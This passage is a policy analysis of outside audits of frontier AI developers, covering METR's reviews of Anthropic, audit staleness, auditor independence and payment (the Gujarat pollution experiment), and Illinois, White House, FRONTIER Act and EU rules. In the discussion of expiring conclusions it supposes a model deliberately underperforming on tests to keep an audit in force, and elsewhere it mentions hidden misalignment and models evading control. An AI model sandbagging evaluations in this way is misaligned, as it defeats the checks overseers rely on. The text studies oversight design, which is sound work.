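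On 5 November METR published two documents based on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the August report would not have concluded this.

The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important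 evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

The lightweight review in October had no redactions, while the much deeper assessment in November had most of its best evidence redacted. Closer access can therefore make the auditors more confident while leaving readers with less to check. An assurance level measures the auditors' confidence. Shareholders are in a similar position because they never see a financial auditor's working papers, but regulators can inspect those papers on their behalf. In METR's case, the public has no way to find out whether another expert who read the redacted evidence would interpret it differently.

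The new arrangement gives METR access closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. Whether it becomes a full AAL-2 audit depends on how METR uses that access over the coming months, for example, whether it reruns Anthropic's tests and checks that release decisions followed the written procedure. AAL-3 would require authority, lasting years, to examine anything in the company.

### How long a conclusion stays valid

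When METR published its misalignment review, the models it covered were 97 days out of date, and Anthropic had already released another model, Opus 5. The opinion on the early warning threshold came 113 days after the date it referred to. Such delays matter more as development speeds up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year.

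An audit's conclusion becomes less reliable as even small changes to the system accumulate. Suppose a developer updates its system every month, and each update has a 10% chance of breaking an assumption behind the conclusion. After six months there is a 53% chance that every assumption still holds, and after a year only 28%. From the seventh month, an annual audit would more likely than not be out of date.

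Stating the dates an audit covers is a simple precaution. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers 16 February to 16 March, much as accounts cover a financial year. Assessing companies over a period also means that audits don't have to wait for product launches. A developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The audit's conclusion should also give the version of the criteria used. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons between its last two reports, so "below the threshold" could mean different things in each.

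Another approach is to write the conclusion so that it covers future models. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic claimed that the report also applied to later models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This saves auditors from repeating their work after every minor update. But someone has to decide whether a new model falls within the scope, and the company has a reason to say it does.

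Brundage and colleagues argue for continuous audit, with each part of the company examined about as often as it changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, large training run or serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's answers, its filters and the tools it can use.

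The audit's conclusion would then work like a licence with conditions. It would name the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If the developer gave the model access to a new tool, the conclusion would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

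It is hard to decide which changes are material. Financial auditors can set a threshold in money, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. If software tracks 200 settings and each changes once a month, the auditors get about ten alerts every working day. Investigating them all would leave little time for other work, but auditors who ignore most of them may miss an important one. A model's behaviour can also shift too gradually to trigger an alert.

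Continuous monitoring also can't make up for weak initial evidence. If the tests of Anthropic's July models could not reveal hidden misalignment, running the same tests every hour would not reveal it either. Monitoring is most useful when the auditors had a sound basis for their conclusion and know what would undermine it.

METR's reviewers said they agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. An auditor in that position could make the conclusion expire as soon as any Anthropic model, released or not, did clearly better than the July models on an agreed set of tests, instead of on a fixed date. Anthropic would have to run those tests on its internal models and report the results promptly. The auditors would have to check for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately underperformed on the tests would keep the old conclusion in force.

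## Independence and who pays the auditor

METR's reviewers sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report, so they probably judged it independently. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic could veto the review would have had good reason to doubt their independence.

Accountants treat independence of mind and independence in appearance as two separate requirements. IESBA (2024), the board that writes the accountants' international code of ethics, defines independence of mind, often called independence in fact, as reaching a conclusion unaffected by anything that compromises professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. Readers can't inspect an auditor's mind, so they rely mostly on appearance. But an auditor with no visible ties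 to a developer may still be too impressed by its engineers to question them.

### Threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) names five threats to auditors' independence: self-interest, self-review, familiarity, advocacy and intimidation. AI auditors also depend on developers for access to models and for future work. An accountant would probably classify this dependence as self-interest or intimidation, but it should be listed separately because it affects even evaluators who take no money from the developer.

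| Threat | How it could arise in an AI audit |
| --- | --- |
| Financial interest | The lead auditor used to work for the developer and still owns shares that a bad report would make less valuable |
| Reviewing one's own advice | A firm designs a bank's procedure for testing its loan model, then audits whether the procedure works |
| Familiarity | An evaluator spends two years at a desk in the developer's office and stops checking what its engineers say |
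| Advocacy | A firm defends a hiring tool in court on the vendor's behalf, then audits the same tool |
| Intimidation | A developer threatens to dismiss the auditor unless it drops a finding about a security flaw |
| Dependence for access or future work | An evaluator expects to lose early access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report on this one |

A firm can reduce some of these threats, for example by asking an impartial expert to review its work. No safeguard can adequately reduce others, such as an auditor's financial interest in an audit client. The rules ban such interests, according to *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a short guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

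A ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit is awkward for frontier AI, because many of the people who understand it best own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to hold direct equity in the developer they audit, but let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Former employees can't always sell their shares quickly, since many frontier developers are private. Auditors may also own a small part of a developer through an index fund, and Brundage and colleagues leave the exact rules for such cases to later work.

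Fees create a financial interest too. In other fields, an audit firm's independence comes into doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least ten of them to stay within 10%, or seven to stay within 15%. There may not be that many willing clients, so Brundage and colleagues suggest AI may need a higher threshold, or audit firms that also do other business.

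Selling other services to an audit client can in itself threaten a firm's independence. Arthur Andersen was the outside auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and also did internal audit and consulting work for it, as a US Senate (2002) investigation found. Andersen had advocated an accounting method for a group of Enron's deals. It later decided that the method broke accounting rules, and the correction cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Andersen had therefore been judging its own advice, for a client it badly wanted to keep. Fox News (2015) reports that the firm estimated its fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year and thought it could manage the risks. Andersen gave up its US licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*, the damage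 to the firm's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business.

### The argument against payment by the auditee

Even an auditor that sells no consulting usually takes its fee from the company it audits. The argument that this corrupts audits has five premises:

1. The auditee chooses the auditor and pays the fee.
2. The auditee wants a favourable report at a low price.
3. Auditors want more work, from this auditee or from others like it.
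4. Auditees can find out which auditors are lenient.
5. Lenient auditors seldom get caught, or lose little when they do.

If all five hold, lenient auditors win business, and strict ones have to relax or lose it. This can happen without bribery, because an auditor who gives the client the benefit of the doubt in every borderline case, perhaps without noticing, will produce the same result.

The first premise describes almost every audit market. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the audited party hired the auditor directly in every market they knew of. The second premise has exceptions. For example, a developer that fears hackers may want a strict auditor to find its weaknesses before hackers do.

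Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client. Suppose a lenient report would secure $1 million in future fees. If the chance of exposure is 20%, a purely selfish auditor will stay honest only if exposure would cost more than $5 million. If the chance is 2%, it would have to cost more than $50 million. Reputation therefore protects readers only where someone is reasonably likely to discover a bad audit. Andersen was one of the best-known accounting firms, but its reputation did not protect Enron's shareholders.

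### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested the argument in Gujarat, an Indian state where a court had required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly pollution audits since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The system had formal safeguards: the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

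The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
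- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, and many of these false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

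In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence for the argument about payment, because it shows that a firm's honesty can depend on the terms it works under.

Average pollution at the factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. This finding is less secure than the one about honesty. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They found no clear effect on air pollution alone. The share of readings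 within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest factories. Those factories had the most to fear from honest reports, since Gujarat's regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly too high.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if they weren't randomly assigned.

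This became a practical problem when Gujarat adopted a system that nobody had tested. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed fee, but 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the on-site repeat checks had still not begun four years later. 3ie, which funded the study, suggests that the reason may be a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random, and they bar anyone who has advised a project from auditing it, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules still need a central pool for fees.

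### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat system would suit audits of hiring tools fairly well. New York could assign the hotel company's auditor at random, set the fee, and have a second auditor recalculate one audit in five from the same log. The second auditor should get the same selection rates, so a large difference would need an explanation.

Frontier developers are a harder case, partly because so few people can audit them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Suppose four organisations can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but one has advised the developer and another has just hired two of the developer's staff. That leaves two without a conflict of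 interest, and choosing between them at random gives little protection because the developer can try to please both.

Repeat checks are also weaker when auditors do few audits. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified 15 readings had a 96% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. With a 20% repeat rate for frontier audits, a firm that did three dishonest ones would have only a 49% chance of having at least one repeated.

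Rechecking a frontier AI audit may be less conclusive than rechecking a pollution reading. The colleges used the same equipment at the same pipe and compared two numbers. A frontier audit often ends in a judgement, such as whether the evidence rules out hidden misalignment, and two honest experts can disagree about that. Paying auditors to match the checker could teach them to guess the checker's opinion. The developer may also have changed the model before the check. It could keep a copy of the audited version for a second team to retest, but that team would need the same confidential access as the first.

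A flat fee is also hard to set. The cost of measuring a factory's pollution is predictable, while the cost of a frontier audit depends heavily on its assurance level. If the fee is too low, the auditor again has a reason to skip work.

### The remedies and their costs

**Bans on consulting.** US law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. A similar ban in AI would keep firms from judging their own advice. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the safety controls it later tests. But a developer couldn't get help from the people who have just studied its weaknesses, and few others may be qualified. The best objection is that the developer would still pay for the audit, and a firm that can sell a client only audits may even be more anxious to keep that work.

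Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor, in either direction, so an auditor is less likely to be judging old friends or hoping for a job with the developer. But recent employees know the current systems best, and much of what they know will be out of date after two years. Brundage and colleagues would let them work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. They admit that a subcontractor might then do all the real work while the lead auditor leads in name only. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

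Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors during the reforms of 2002, but it did not become law. A new auditor has to learn the company from the beginning, which is expensive and makes mistakes more likely in the first year. The best objection comes from Gujarat, where the old system already had a three-year limit and still produced false reports. An auditor who loses one client to rotation needs to attract another, and a reputation for leniency makes that easier.

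The cheapest remedy is to publish who paid the auditor, how much, and on what terms, though this exposes some confidential contract terms. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, already requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Illinois law has rules on conflicts of interest, but the White House accord has none. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, though. A hospital that learns an auditor gets 40% of its income from the developer can't tell how much to discount the report, and may have no other report to read.

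If a regulator appoints the auditor, the developer can't choose a lenient one. But the regulator has to know which auditors are competent, and the developer has to show its secrets to a firm it might not trust. The auditor may also try to please the regulator instead of the developer, which is no better if the government wants a national champion to pass. Gujarat addresses this with software that assigns auditors without input from officials, but that works only with a large pool of auditors.

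A pool funded by a levy on developers could pay for audits. At a rate of 0.01%, a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing would contribute $1 million, about the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit. Public money could pay instead, but governments might cut the budget. Either arrangement achieves little if developers still choose their auditors. Whoever runs the pool also gains power over the auditors, and an industry body would answer to the companies under audit. The Gujarat experiment didn't test this risk, because the researchers raised the money and ran the pool themselves.

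**Insurer-funded audits.** An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents wants to know how likely they are. Brundage and colleagues therefore call insurers "natural principals" for auditors, though two of them work at AIUC, which sells AI certification and has an interest in the idea. Insurers would probably pass the cost on to developers through premiums. The best objection is that an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, and an audit would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The audit is worth $250 million a year to society but only $2.5 million to the insurer, which may not be enough to pay for an AAL-3 audit. Insurers are therefore better suited to fund audits of ordinary products, where the policy covers most of the likely harm.

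Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is so little evidence outside studies like the one in Gujarat. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. For frontier developers, the closest match to the Gujarat system would be an outside body that appoints the auditor for several years, pays it from a levy and has a second team redo part of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer appointments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. A long appointment increases familiarity, but it also stops the developer from dismissing the auditor over one bad report.

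### Evaluators who need an invitation

Changing who pays an evaluator does not guarantee it access to AI models. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so an evaluator that wants to see a company's next model has to stay on good terms with that company, even if a charity provides all its funding.

This can be an argument for tolerating some dependence. An evaluator that insisted on perfect independence might see only what the public can see, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to read the company's unpublished examples. Good relations may also lead to better access later, as they may have for METR.

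Under this pressure, an evaluator might soften a sentence or decide not to ask for an awkward document, and no reader would know. Brundage and colleagues add that reports of safety problems can bring bad publicity, which gives developers a reason to hide information and evaluators a reason to tone down their criticism. METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that dependence doesn't always silence an evaluator, but not how often other evaluators have held back. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that, in the worst case, third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

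A listed company that dismisses its financial auditor has to find another because the law requires an audit, but a developer that drops a voluntary evaluator can go without one. Until the law requires audits of frontier models, an evaluator can partly protect itself by negotiating in advance for access to the developer's next several models and the right to publish its conclusions. The developer then can't end the arrangement after the first harsh report.

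## Which laws and commitments require audits

As of December 2026, a frontier developer in the United States can still legally refuse an audit. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring these audits, but the requirement doesn't take effect until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and members of Congress have proposed a federal audit requirement that would replace the Illinois one. The European Union already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, but it asks for less outside review of AI models.

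### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a "large frontier developer" must publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance.

A developer counts as large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that crosses these thresholds later has 90 days to hire an auditor. The revenue threshold leaves a gap, because a start-up that had raised billions from investors could train one of the world's most powerful models without an audit if its revenue was still below $500 million.

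The framework covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

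The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to follow its framework, review it yearly and publish a transparency report with each new model. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and must not materially mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The required audit doesn't directly cover the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because both are outside that section. An auditor could still ask about incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

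The Act requires every framework to address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, measures to reduce risk, and a review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively. The developer in the earlier example, which promised only to run tests and hold a meeting, would fail this audit because its framework contains no threshold and no response to a bad result. But a developer that set a very high threshold could pass, because the Act doesn't specify a level.

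#### Who may do the audit

Under the Act, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established set of rules, but no comparable set is generally accepted for frontier AI. The Act also doesn't specify whether audits must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two developers could comply with audits of very different depth.

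Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result, so an audit firm can't own the developer's shares or earn a bonus for a clean report. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which will want to be hired again. The Act has no express ban on consulting, no cooling-off period for staff, and no rule against dismissing an auditor who is about to report unfavorable findings.

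The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or tests of the model, so a developer could argue that the auditor has no right to either. The auditor could reasonably reply that the report must assess whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework, and that documents alone seldom show this.

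The developer can protect its secrets by making auditors work at its offices and restricting them from taking notes or keeping copies. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later, and a second auditor would have little to check.

#### The report and its consequences

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, name everyone who took part, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

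Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

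Officials can ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer redact their copy too. This is a serious weakness because the attorney general may be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. A separate clause exempts from public records requests any unredacted audit report that the state holds, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps during an investigation.

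A bad report doesn't stop a release or trigger an automatic penalty. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law, and the attorney general can use a published finding to look for violations. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost no more than getting one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, even $3 million is only 0.03% of revenue, so the publicity would probably worry it more than the fine.

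#### Federal rules and other states

A developer can meet its Illinois duties by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has approved. The federal rules must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, and these requirements must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. Once the developer declares that it will follow the federal rules, breaking them counts as a violation in Illinois. A voluntary commitment wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anyone to have an audit.

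California and New York already had frontier AI laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that both states use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois, though New York adds a minimum computing cost of $100 million. Neither state requires an audit. In California, a developer has to publish a framework that covers its use of outside assessors, but no outsider has to verify that the developer follows it. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Two later California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may act as an auditor.

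Developers will probably use much the same framework in all three states, so officials in California and New York could use the published Illinois audits as evidence. Levi and colleagues, whose law firm advises companies, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. This could help them find missing records, though the Act wouldn't require them to publish the results.

### The White House accord

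Companies will hire auditors sooner under the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 than under the Illinois law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the six signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company agreed to put technical safety controls in place, form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

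The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have held a meeting of the board committee by then.

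Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. An auditor could spend January advising on the standards, but would then be reviewing its own advice. The companies have also set no deadline for finishing an audit. The December commitments don't specify what a report must contain, who may read it or what happens if it is bad.

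Desai's complaint that the accord defines neither "auditor" nor "independence" is more pressing now that the companies have less than a month to choose an auditor. Anthropic could presumably name METR and another company could name an accounting firm that had never tested a model, and both would have hired "an external auditor". A company could also hire a firm in which it held shares, a practice Illinois will forbid.

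The companies face no legal penalty for breaking the promise, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) includes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The promise may still have some effect, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it does, the definitions the companies adopt now could become the starting point for the rules.

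### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to have a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
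| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue and spending thresholds | Revenue above $500 million last year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Main question | Did the developer follow the state's rules and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
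| Frequency | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
| Who must receive the full report | Developer | Developer, then the Commerce Department | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time |
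| Maximum penalty for having no audit or assessment | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

All three apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that went a year without the federal audit could owe up to $365 million, which is much harder to treat as a business expense than the Illinois penalty. The yearly audit would also have firmer criteria, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework.

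Under the bill, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. This test is sensible but very difficult to audit against. Suppose a model might help an attacker kill 1,000 people. If one IVO puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the first expects 0.1 deaths and the second expects 10. Both would then have to compare that figure with benefits such as faster medical research, which are just as uncertain. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, so Cotra's objection that the science isn't ready applies fully here.

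After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary that includes the IVO's judgement. If new evidence undermined a favourable conclusion, the IVO would have to report this within seven days, which would partly solve the problem of audits going out of date between yearly reviews.

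An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An auditor's finding could therefore lead directly to a model being switched off, which can't happen under the Illinois Act.

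The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, firms might refuse the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a careless IVO would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits, and readers of its assessments would have to rely on the government to revoke its licence.

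#### Supporters and opponents

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one national standard instead of different rules in each state. Representative Scott Franklin says the bill would cover only a handful of companies and no start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Its support helps the sponsors, but OpenAI would also benefit from having a single set of rules.

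Much of the opposition began with a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the biggest controversy was over the three-year block on state laws.

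The July bill's own block on state laws has no end date, but it covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could not enforce laws that impose new duties on AI developers in these areas, so Illinois probably could not enforce its audit requirement. New York City's law on hiring tools would probably survive because it regulates the employers that use them.

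The bill could block state laws before federal audits begin. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, the block would take effect at once, but developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire a federal auditor. IVO assessments could start later still, because very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence. If the government issued that licence in January 2028, the assessments might not begin until January 2029.

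In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. The first objection has some force because the developer would still choose its IVO, although the government would check the IVO's independence before licensing it. The second matters because an auditor who arrives months after a decision may find only the company's later explanation of it.

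The bill has made little visible progress. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by 17 September the full House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer.

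The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences between states.

### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's audits of online platforms give some idea of what Illinois can expect. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated, including Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The audits cover the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see and the company's own assessment of risks, such as harm to children or elections. They don't assess general-purpose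 models.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. For each duty under the DSA, and each commitment in a code of conduct that the platform has joined, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The rules require reasonable assurance, whereas Illinois doesn't specify a level of assurance. They also give auditors access to data and premises, and oblige the platform to answer auditors' questions. An audit firm can't have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, can't sell it such services in the 12 months after, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row.

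If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a plan setting out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The Commission and the national regulator receive the audit report and the plan. The platform must publish both within three months of receiving the report, but may leave out confidential information. A bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA.

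Platforms published the first reports in November 2024. Large accounting firms had carried out most of the audits, and many of the overall opinions were negative. A negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 duties and failed one would get the same overall opinion as a platform that failed all 50. Under the Illinois rules, an auditor could say that the first platform had "substantially complied" and describe the failure separately. That is fairer to the platform, but an auditor who wants to please a client can also use the phrase for a platform with many more failures.

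The first DSA audit reports were less informative on the hardest and most disputed questions. The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks to society, but auditors had no agreed benchmark for what that means, and several relied on the platform's own interpretation. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the same company.

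In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X, for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine came from an investigation the Commission had opened two years earlier, before anyone had completed an audit. The audits may help officials decide where to look, but they still have to gather their own evidence.

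### Outside review under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires outside review for only some high-risk AI systems. Tools that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan are classed as high-risk, but their makers can check compliance themselves. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the maker needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied EU-approved technical standards. For AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, a notified body examines the AI as part of the product.

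These reviews happen before a product goes on sale and lead to a certificate. Makers were due to meet most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The bank and the hotel company in the earlier examples would therefore have more time to comply, but the AI Act won't require an independent audit of either tool even after the rules apply.

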